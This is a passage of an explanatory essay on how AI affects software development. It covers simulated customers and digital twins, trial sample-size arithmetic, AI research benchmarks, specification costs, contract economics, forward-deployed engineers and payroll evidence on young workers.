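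When Maier and colleagues asked models for a numerical rating, the models nearly always chose 3, while most real people chose 4 or 5. The researchers then asked the models for a sentence or two instead. Software turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each rating. A reply that fell between "likely" and "very likely" counted partly toward each. With GPT-4o, this brought the spread of simulated ratings much closer to the real one.

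Maier and colleagues tested whether the simulated ratings could pick out the more popular ideas. Because real surveys are noisy, they split each survey's respondents into random halves and measured how well the two halves' average ratings agreed across the 57 products. The correlation between simulated and real averages was about 90% as strong as the correlation between the two halves. A conventional machine-learning model trained on half of the surveys reached only 65% on the rest, even though the language model was given none of the survey results.

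That is an impressive result for a company deciding which toothpaste ideas to pursue, but it depends on reference statements that the researchers wrote by hand and tuned to these 57 surveys, so the method could do worse on others. The method also predicts what people say they would buy, which may differ from what they actually buy. Gamma's users said they wanted their text left alone and then preferred the edited version, so even a perfect simulation of their survey answers would have been wrong about which version they preferred.

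Food preferences are harder to predict. *TasteBench* (2026) tested whether models could predict how panels of ordinary consumers would rank products in the same category. Given two products, the best model picked the one the panel preferred 66.1% of the time, and the median panelist's own ratings matched the panel's preference 65.0% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and the highest achievable score was roughly 82.5%, because panels don't agree perfectly with each other. The model thus did about as well as one typical taster, but a single taster is a poor guide to the panel's preferences when its members agree so little.

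### Predicting one particular customer

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of digital twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They conducted 19 new studies, with 164 measured outcomes, on the original participants from *Twin-2K-500* and their twins. The studies covered subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. Each twin had its person's full survey answers in context, and most twins used GPT-4.1.

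| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is the average closeness of each prediction to the person's answer, scored as in the earlier study. The correlation measures how well the twins could tell people apart, for instance by predicting higher ratings for people who gave higher ratings. Two and a half hours of survey answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over a handful of demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The survey answers did help the twins rank people, though a correlation of 0.20 is weak. The twins' answers were also closer to the model's answers when it had no information about the person than to the person's own answers.

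In terms of the earlier model of clinics, the twins' answers gave a fair estimate of the shared part but captured hardly any of the private part. Even their averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about the error expected from asking ten people at random. Asking 100 people would reduce the error, but creating more twins wouldn't, because they all err in the same direction. A company whose customers are clinics might find it simpler to phone ten of them.

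Park and colleagues got better results for individuals. Their richest simulations gave the same answer as the real person 73% of the time, and the same answer as a simulation that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographics matched the uninformed simulation more often than the person. A newer model may explain part of the improvement, but Peng and colleagues also tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much success. The choice of questions probably explains more. The General Social Survey asks about religion, politics and family, and a two-hour conversation about someone's life and opinions covers many of the same topics. Peng and colleagues asked about things that the original survey had barely covered.

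Park and colleagues also had people play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interview and survey didn't improve predictions of what people would do in these games. Simulations that used them had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. The simulations tended to choose whatever earned the most money, which real players often didn't. A clinic owner deciding whether to pay $80 a month is arguably more like these players than like someone giving an opinion on religion.

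A twin's answers can draw only on what its person has revealed and what can be inferred from that. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for guessing another four in ten. A twin of the clinic's receptionist would have information about the Hales only if she had mentioned them. So, in line with the weak conclusion, whoever builds the twin still needs contact with her.

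The strong conclusion has weaker support, because an AI system conducted all 1,052 interviews. In pilot tests, its transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers as those of trained human interviewers. The participants had agreed to talk and were getting $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, so the physiotherapist with the bad back might be less forthcoming. But the interviews could be shorter, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

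### Familiar products and new ones

Maier and colleagues think their method works for toothpaste because people have written so much about toothpaste in forums and reviews. They warn that the method will not produce valid preferences for subjects with little training data. Physiotherapy receptionists have probably written much less about diary software.

People tend to stay with an option that somebody has preselected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues tested twins for this effect in one of their studies. The twins showed it strongly in a well-known published experiment but not at all in a newly designed one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the published experiment, so its success there is little evidence that it can predict reactions to something new.

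The 57 personal-care ideas were also hypothetical products, but in a very familiar category. A waiting list for canceled appointments would be similar, since many businesses have one and people have written about them. Software that rearranged the whole day whenever somebody canceled would be a harder test. The model could still roughly predict general reactions, such as annoyance when an appointment moves, but not how the staff of this clinic would cope.

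Some of the twins' errors could make a software product look better than it is. The twins were more comfortable than their human counterparts with algorithms in hiring and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. They also answered factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. A company that tested an AI booking assistant on such twins would tend to conclude that customers trust it and understand every screen. When Toubia and colleagues compared demand at different prices, the twins' demand fell as prices rose, much as real people's did, but it didn't match people's when the product was free. Such twins could therefore mislead a company deciding whether to offer a free version.

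### How many users a trial needs

A trial avoids these problems because real customers supply the answers. But it can need an enormous number of them.

Suppose 5% of the visitors to the booking company's website sign up, and the company hopes that a new page will raise this to 5.25%. The number of visitors that an A/B test needs for each version is approximately

*n* = 16*σ*² / *δ*²,

where *σ*² is the variance of the outcome from one visitor to the next and *δ* is the difference the company wants to be able to detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In the standard normal distribution these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7.

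For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so here it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The difference is 0.0025. That gives

16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025² = 121,600

visitors per version, or 243,200 in all. With 1,000 visitors a week, the trial would take nearly five years. Because the formula squares the difference, a rise to 5.5% would need only a quarter as many visitors, and a rise to 6% only 7,600 per version.

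A company whose business tool has 200 users can put 100 in each group. If 5% of the users of the old version do something the company wants, the new version would have to raise that to about 17% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few changes to a working product more than triple such a rate. (The formula understates the number of users needed for such a large increase, because the variance rises too, so the 17% figure uses the average of the two variances.)

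The company may be able to run trials with patients as well as with its users, which gives it more people to experiment on. If patients miss 6% of appointments and a new reminder might cut that to 5%, a trial needs about 9,000 appointments per version to detect the difference. With 200 clinics that each see 150 patients a week, the company could have a result in under a week, while one clinic alone would need more than two years. Patients can only help test what they see, so a trial of the receptionist's screen is still limited to the 200 clinics.

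A company that first tests the change on simulated customers, to learn how large a trial to plan, may plan one that is far too small. Park and colleagues simulated five published psychology experiments, and even their richest simulations exaggerated the effects, by a median factor of 4.9. The simulations ranked the effects roughly correctly, with a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are too few to rely on. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a company that relied on an effect exaggerated by 4.9 would recruit only a twenty-fourth of the users it needed. In the sign-up example, it would stop at about 5,000 visitors per version and have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting the improvement.

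### Cheap versions and scarce attention

Coding agents have greatly reduced the work of producing something to test. A company that once compared its current sign-up page with one alternative can now produce 20 alternatives in a morning. But if it still has only 1,000 visitors a week, testing all 21 pages at once gives each about 48 visitors a week, compared with 500 when it tested two.

Testing more versions also makes it more likely that one will win by luck. If none of 20 new pages is better than the old one, each still has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, and the chance that at least one does can be as high as 40%. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence for each page, which raises the 16 in the formula to about 30. So as versions get cheaper to make, it matters more which ones a company shows to its customers.

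Simulated customers could help with that choice even if they are mediocre predictors. If the appeal of the 20 pages follows a bell curve and the simulation's ratings have a correlation of *r* with it, the page with the highest rating will be, on average, 1.87*r* standard deviations more appealing than a page chosen at random. That gain is 1.87 for a perfect simulation, 0.93 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.37 for a correlation of 0.2. A gain of 0.93 is large for an afternoon's computing. Maier and colleagues suggest using their method this way, to screen ideas before paying human panels to judge the best ones.

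### Trials with a few users

A small company mostly needs to find out whether something is badly wrong, and that takes far fewer people than measuring a small improvement. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, someone who watches *n* of them will see it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 30% of receptionists can't find the button for moving an appointment, an observer who watches five receptionists has an 83% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The observer also sees where they looked first, which a sign-up rate wouldn't show. But a problem that affects one receptionist in 100 has only a 5% chance of appearing in five sessions.

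A prototype lets a company do this before it has finished the product, and the company can show the same person two versions, which removes much of the noise from differences between people. Suppose receptionists take 90 seconds on average to book an appointment, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the company wants to detect a saving of 10 seconds. With separate groups, the formula gives 144 receptionists per version, or 288 in total, which is more than the company has. If each receptionist uses both versions, and those who are fast with one tend to be fast with the other (a correlation of 0.8), about 30 are enough. Half should start with one version and half with the other, because people get quicker with practice and their preferences can depend on what they saw first.

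A company can also release a change to a few customers in a form it can easily undo. The clinic could use the new diary for a week while the receptionist keeps the paper one. She would notice the Hales side by side on the second day, and the clinic could go back to the paper diary until somebody fixed the new one. Some releases can't be undone this way, such as one that texts the wrong time to every patient, so those need more checking beforehand.

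If a change is easy to reverse, the company can also act on weaker evidence. Suppose one of two equally cheap designs really gets 10% of users to try the waiting list and the other gets 5%. With 100 users each, a standard test would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time, but the better design would be ahead about nine times in ten. The company should choose whichever is ahead and keep watching the results. If the true rates were 5% and 5.25%, the choice would be close to a coin toss, but choosing the worse design would make little difference.

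None of these methods obviously requires a human. An agent could record a receptionist's screen, build both prototypes, alternate their order, and restore the old version if complaints rose. But it would need good judgment about which trials are worth the customers' time.

### Choosing what to try

The best evidence on that kind of judgment comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended tasks like those AI companies work on, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model under test acted as a researcher, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. The researcher could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours, so it had to choose its experiments carefully, as a company with few users has to choose its trials.

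Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, without using AI to design experiments or interpret results, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison. The score measured the computing time a model needed to match a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, and the experts' $9,123. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

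This counts strongly against the view that AI can't choose what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the human ones, so the objection that the models were only recombining known methods would apply to the human entrants too.

Applying the result to product trials requires more caution. A TasteVal experiment can quickly return a fairly precise score, while a trial in a clinic may take weeks to produce a handful of ambiguous complaints. The models' weakness at separating real improvements from chance would also matter more in a clinic. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A product agent with the same habit would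 keep changing the clinic's diary in response to quiet weeks that were due to chance.

The researchers had also decided in advance what counted as success. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn tried hiding the scoring method from two older models, which then had to build their own measures of progress. The models' efficiency roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Even then, the models still had a fixed goal. At the clinic, the owner's goal changed from fewer phone calls to fuller rooms, so an agent that ran excellent trials on reducing phone calls would have been working on the wrong problem.

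TasteVal did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) examined this in political science by comparing models' proposals with the published work of a leading researcher. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. That is a demanding standard, and a model that falls short of it could still have a better idea for the clinic than most developers would. But the owner would have an advantage over both, because the owner can say which problem the clinic would pay to solve.

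## Jobs, contracts and costs when code is cheap

Even if agents do all the coding, somebody still has to find out which problem the clinic would pay to solve and what a solution must do. As the rest of the project gets cheaper, this work becomes a larger share of the cost.

Suppose a software project costs $100,000, with $20,000 going on specifying and $80,000 on everything else. If agents make everything else ten times cheaper, that part falls to $8,000 and the project costs $28,000. Specifying is now 71% of the total, although nobody spends an hour more on it than before. In general, if specifying is a share *s* of the original cost and everything else becomes *k* times cheaper, the new cost as a fraction of the old is

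*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*.

This is the arithmetic Brooks used, with specifying as the part whose cost the new tool doesn't reduce. A second tenfold saving on everything else would only cut the total from $28,000 to $20,800, and no saving there could bring it below $20,000.

On the same figures, firms have a strong reason to automate specifying, though people who call it the bottleneck often take this as good news for those who do it. Halving the cost of specifying would have saved 10% of the original project's cost, but it would save 36% of the cheaper project's. Making everything else ten times cheaper again would save less than that.

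The $20,000 may change too. Teams used to specify carefully partly because a misunderstanding could waste much of the $80,000. If a rebuild costs $8,000, a team can afford to build something after a short conversation and see what the customer objects to. But extra drafts take more of the customer's and the specifier's time.

### How many jobs, and at what pay?

The number of jobs depends on how much more software customers order when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 1, a 1% price cut raises orders by about 1%, and if it is 2, by about 2%. With a constant elasticity *ε*, if the price falls to 28% of its old level, the number of projects grows by a factor of 0.28 to the power −*ε*.

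Suppose the industry used to complete 100 projects a year with 20 people specifying and 80 doing everything else. Suppose also that wages are the only cost and stay the same, and that firms pass the whole saving on to customers.

| Elasticity of demand | Projects | People specifying | People doing everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
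| 0.5 | 189 | 38 | 15 | 53 |
| 1 | 357 | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,276 | 255 | 102 | 357 |

The technology could eliminate almost three-quarters of the jobs or more than triple them. Jobs in specifying grow if demand responds at all to price, but other jobs shrink unless the elasticity is above about 1.8. If part of the remaining $8,000 pays for computing power, there will be fewer of these other jobs than the table shows. Voss's assumption that demand for software has no practical ceiling corresponds to the rows near the bottom of the table.

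Pay for specifying depends on how many people can do it. In the row for an elasticity of 1, specifying gains 51 jobs and everything else loses 51. Firms will have no reason to raise wages if all the programmers who lose their jobs can learn to interview receptionists, but if few can, firms will compete for people who already know how. If that doubled specifiers' pay, the project would cost $48,000 instead of $28,000, and customers would order fewer projects. Customers who build their own software also do the specifying, but they aren't paid a specifier's wage for it. If an agent can question the receptionist well enough, fewer people will be needed to specify too.

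### Steering and staffing

Google DeepMind, which makes AI agents, has given a rough indication of how much direction they still need. It said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic's report that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions is compatible with this, since an agent can write every line of a change that an engineer asked for and corrected.

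The 88% includes steering other than telling the agent what users want, such as noticing that it has misread an error message. The engineers are also working on their employer's own systems, where they may already know the requirements. The figure shows that people were still involved in most changes, but not how often the agent lacked information that only a customer could have given it.

The shift should also appear in staffing ratios. Ng reports that some teams have gone from eight engineers per product manager to as few as one, which is what we would expect from the cost arithmetic if engineers had become eight times as productive and product managers had not. But this is one observer's account, and a ratio can fall that far because a firm hired seven product managers or because it dismissed seven engineers. The ratio also becomes a poor measure once engineers make product decisions themselves,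 as Ng says they do on the fastest teams. A team of five engineers and no product manager might spend more time with customers than a team with one of each.

### Engineers at the customer's office

AI companies are also hiring people to work inside their customers' organizations. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) defines the role as a software engineer embedded with a customer to build a vendor's product into the customer's systems. The job began at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. Palantir had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers until 2016, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). Forward-deployed engineers alternate between the customer's team and the team that builds the core product, so they can bring back what they learn. At the clinic, such an engineer would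 fix the Hales' bookings on site and then suggest a "keep apart" button to colleagues at headquarters.

Demand for forward deployed engineers has grown quickly. Rijo reports that postings for the role on the job site Indeed rose by over 800% in nine months of 2025, though the starting number may have been very small. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (Liang, 2026) reports that by June 2026 AI companies were racing to hire these engineers because the industry's focus was moving from building models to getting businesses to use them. *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, mentions a $1 billion investment by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in an organization meant to embed thousands of engineers with customers. OpenAI has set up a separate Deployment Company and agreed to buy the consultancy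 Tomoro.

These companies have the best coding agents and strong reasons to use them, yet they pay people to work directly with customers. This is good evidence that somebody at least has to be in contact with the customer. It also suggests that the companies don't yet trust agents to do the whole job for a large client.

How much it supports the strong conclusion depends on how the engineers spend their time. Orosz describes the role as a mix of software, sales and platform engineering. Some of the work is connecting a product to old databases, which is hard but has little to do with finding out what anyone wants, and some is reassuring a client who has spent a lot of money. A bank might insist on a human because it wants someone it can hold responsible for access to its records. None of these accounts measures how much time the engineers spend finding out what clients want, or compares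 the engineers with an AI agent given the same access.

The salary limits which customers can have one. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, puts it at more than $188,000 a year, or about $3,600 a week. Three years of packaged booking software would cost the clinic less than one week of that salary. For customers this small, the realistic alternatives are a local developer, an agent that asks questions, or the receptionist building the program herself.

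### Who pays for what nobody specified

Suppose the clinic's owner had agreed to pay a fixed price of $6,000 for the booking system, based on those two sentences about online booking and reminders. When the Hales meet in the waiting room, the owner says that a working diary obviously keeps them apart, as the old one did. The developer says that nobody mentioned them and asks for another $800. Both have a point, and the contract doesn't settle the dispute because it contains only what the owner thought to write down.

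They could have agreed instead that the owner would pay for the developer's time and expenses. The developer would then add the work on the new rule to the next bill, but would have less reason to work quickly. Economists call this a cost-plus contract, and software firms usually call their version time and materials.

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modeled this choice after studying private construction, where buyers also struggle to describe in advance everything they need. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, give a simpler version. Let *τ* be the probability that the written design covers everything that turns out to matter. If it does, the buyer gets the project's full value under either contract. If it doesn't, the buyer gets *v*₁ under cost-plus and a smaller amount *v*₀ under a fixed price, because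 the two sides waste time and goodwill renegotiating. Building costs *c*₁ under cost-plus and a smaller amount *c*₀ under a fixed price, which gives the contractor a reason to economize. The buyer therefore does better with cost-plus when

(1 − *τ*)(*v*₁ − *v*₀) > *c*₁ − *c*₀.

The left side is the expected loss from haggling and the right side is the saving from stronger incentives. If haggling would cost the clinic $4,000 and paying by the hour would add $1,000 to the bill, cost-plus is better whenever the chance of a gap in the specification is above 25%. Complex projects cost more to describe completely, so buyers leave more out. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that cost-plus suits complex projects and fixed prices suit simple ones.

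Cheap code affects both sides of this inequality. If building costs fall tenfold, the $1,000 saving from stronger incentives might fall to $100. If the loss from haggling stayed at $4,000, cost-plus would then be better even when the chance of a gap was only 3%. But the loss from haggling should fall too, because there is less to argue about when a change costs $80 instead of $800. If it also fell tenfold, to $400, cost-plus would still be better only when the chance of a gap was above 25%. The loss probably falls by less than that, because a fast agent doesn't shorten the meetings or repair the ill will, so cost-plus probably becomes more attractive. But if an agent asked good enough questions to cut the chance of a gap from 40% to 10%, say, the clinic could go back to a fixed price.

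Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis tested related predictions on building contracts in Northern California. They argued that fixed-price contracts go with competitive bidding, because contractors can bid only on something definite, and that cost-plus contracts go with negotiation. From 1995 to 2000, private buyers of non-residential buildings negotiated 44% of their projects and put only 18% out to open competitive bidding. They were more likely to negotiate complex projects, and negotiated projects tended to go to larger and more experienced contractors. Public agencies, whose rules strongly favor competitive bidding, used it for 97% of their building projects. Bajari and colleagues suspect that this makes complex public projects less efficient.

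They also discuss another possible explanation for the pattern. A buyer learns little from a sealed bid except a price, but in a negotiation the contractor can point out mistakes in the plans before anybody signs. Buyers of complex buildings may therefore negotiate as much to get a better specification as to avoid later quarrels. For software, this would favor choosing a developer early and writing the specification together.

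Incomplete specifications are expensive even for something as standardized as a road. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts after signing accounted for 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. Contractors expected these costs and raised their bids to cover them.

### Reputation in the Indian software industry

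Another problem with software is that an outsider often can't tell whose fault an overrun is. Banerjee and Duflo (2000) studied this in India in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, using data they collected on 230 projects by 125 custom software firms.

Olken (2008) explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* how trust affects the choice of software contract. Neither side knows how difficult a project is until the work starts, and when it runs late each can blame the other. A fixed price puts all the risk on the software firm and tempts the buyer to ask for extras. The firm would rather charge for time and materials, but then a bad firm could let costs run over at the buyer's expense. So buyers should agree to pay by the hour only when they have some reason to trust the firm, such as having hired it before or sharing a parent company with it. They should also trust older firms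 more, if bad ones tend to lose their customers and close.

Banerjee and Duflo sorted contracts into fixed-price, mixed, and time and materials, and examined who paid for overruns. They found that both the original contract and the result of any renegotiation varied with characteristics of the firm that plausibly reflect its reputation. These are correlations, and a firm's age or its history with a client can matter for reasons other than reputation. For example, a repeat client may bring vaguer projects because the firm already knows the client's business.

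Buyers have some reason to be wary of time-and-materials contracts. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, which analyzes 93 projects by one large Indian vendor, builds on earlier findings that offshore vendors earn more on average from these contracts than from fixed-price ones. Some of that difference could arise because better firms get the time-and-materials contracts, as Banerjee and Duflo's argument implies.

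The clinic is in a weak position because it might buy a booking system once in ten years and can't threaten to take its next project elsewhere. Cheap code could help by letting the owner split the project into a series of small orders, each of which the developer has to earn. If a first draft costs $200, the owner can buy it, see how the developer reacts to the news about the Hales, and then decide whether to order a second. The same arrangement would work with a company that sells an AI agent.

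### Codified and tacit work in payroll data

If knowledge outside the training data protects jobs, as Voss expects, the effect might already show up in employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for this effect in records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment in their sample had grown by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). Experienced workers showed no comparable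 gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young workers, not letting more go, and base pay had changed little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then asked whether the kind of knowledge a job requires could explain this. They use one index for codified knowledge and another for tacit knowledge, but describe them differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the codified index is based on how much formal education an occupation requires, and the tacit index on required work experience and on-the-job training. Both also use related items from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. In the appendix, the researchers sort O*NET items into the two kinds of knowledge and give them to a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, which reads 7,514 job titles and descriptions and scores each job from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and again for tacit knowledge. The researchers average the scores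 for each occupation and classify it as high or low in each kind of knowledge depending on whether its score is above the average for all workers.

Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations with high codified scores, and faster for mid-career and senior workers in occupations with high tacit scores. The codified result is no longer statistically significant once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of workers in an occupation who went to college, so it is hard to separate from other changes affecting graduates. The tacit result remains significant after that adjustment. They call both results purely suggestive.

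*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the results, says they can't yet answer definitively whether AI caused the main finding, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers. Taking college education into account reduces the gap from 18 percentage points to 9. Employment in exposed occupations had also followed a different path before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

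The tacit result fits Voss's view, but the index mostly measures skill that people gain through practice, including repairing machines and growing food, which isn't what Voss is talking about. Some of the growth in high-tacit jobs could come from experienced mechanics, whose jobs have no bearing on who will specify software. The work of specifying also falls into both categories. "Customer needs assessment" counts as tacit, as part of customer service, while analyzing needs and product requirements to create a design counts as codified, along with programming.

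Neither index measures what anyone knows about a particular customer, so a receptionist's job would get the same scores at every clinic, whether or not the receptionist had heard of the Hales. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list receptionists among the jobs that people can't do from home but that are relatively exposed to AI.

### Where the next specifiers learn

Fewer junior jobs now could mean fewer experienced people later. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) explains how their number could fall even if every young worker still finds a job.

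In Ide's economic model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill. Their knowledge is tacit, so a novice can acquire it only by working alongside an expert, and then enters the next period with that expert's skill. Each expert needs several novices for routine tasks, some of which machines can take over. The least skilled experts employ nobody, because hiring novices wouldn't be profitable.

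Suppose there are 12 novices and each expert needs four. The three best experts, with skills of 10, 8 and 6, employ all the novices, who learn from them and form a next generation with an average skill of 8. Then machines take over a quarter of the novices' work, so each expert needs only three. That frees three novices, and a fourth expert with a skill of 4 can now employ them and start work. Output rises at once because four experts are producing instead of three, and all 12 novices still have jobs. But the next generation's average skill is only 7, because three novices learned from the weakest expert.

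In Ide's model, novices would pay to stay with the best experts, because what they learn there will raise their earnings for the rest of their careers. But they have no savings, and they can't borrow because a bank can't repossess what someone has learned, so the most they can do is work for nothing. This leaves the best experts with more applicants than places, and when they automate, they ignore the future income their former novices lose. Ide finds that better automation of junior work can therefore leave present and future generations worse off in total, even though output rises at first.

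Automation can also raise the next generation's average skill. If it saves the experts enough supervision time for each to run two projects with three novices apiece, the two best experts can employ all 12 novices, and the average rises to 9. In Ide's model, technology that creates new tasks for novices also raises skill, because the best experts then hire more of them. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but direct evidence on who now learns from whom is scarce. The payroll data show that firms have hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but not where those people went instead.

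For people who specify software, the knowledge at risk is what carries over from one customer to the next. A senior analyst can teach a junior to ask whether any patients should never meet, to notice when a receptionist skips a free slot, and to doubt her first explanation. Teaching the junior about the Hales would be of little use, because they matter only at one clinic. The harm Ide describes would therefore be smaller if most of the work is learning new facts each time. It would also be smaller if agents pick up good interviewing habits from transcripts, as they seem to have picked up good habits from the best support staff.

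Junior programmers used to get some of this training while coding. A junior who wrote the booking calendar would have seen the analyst's notes, misunderstood a rule, and heard from the receptionist what was wrong. If an agent writes the calendar, the analyst no longer needs the junior for that. A firm could still send juniors to the clinic to listen, and they would have more time for it with less coding to do. But the firm would have to pay for those hours itself, and a junior could take the skill to a competitor a year later.
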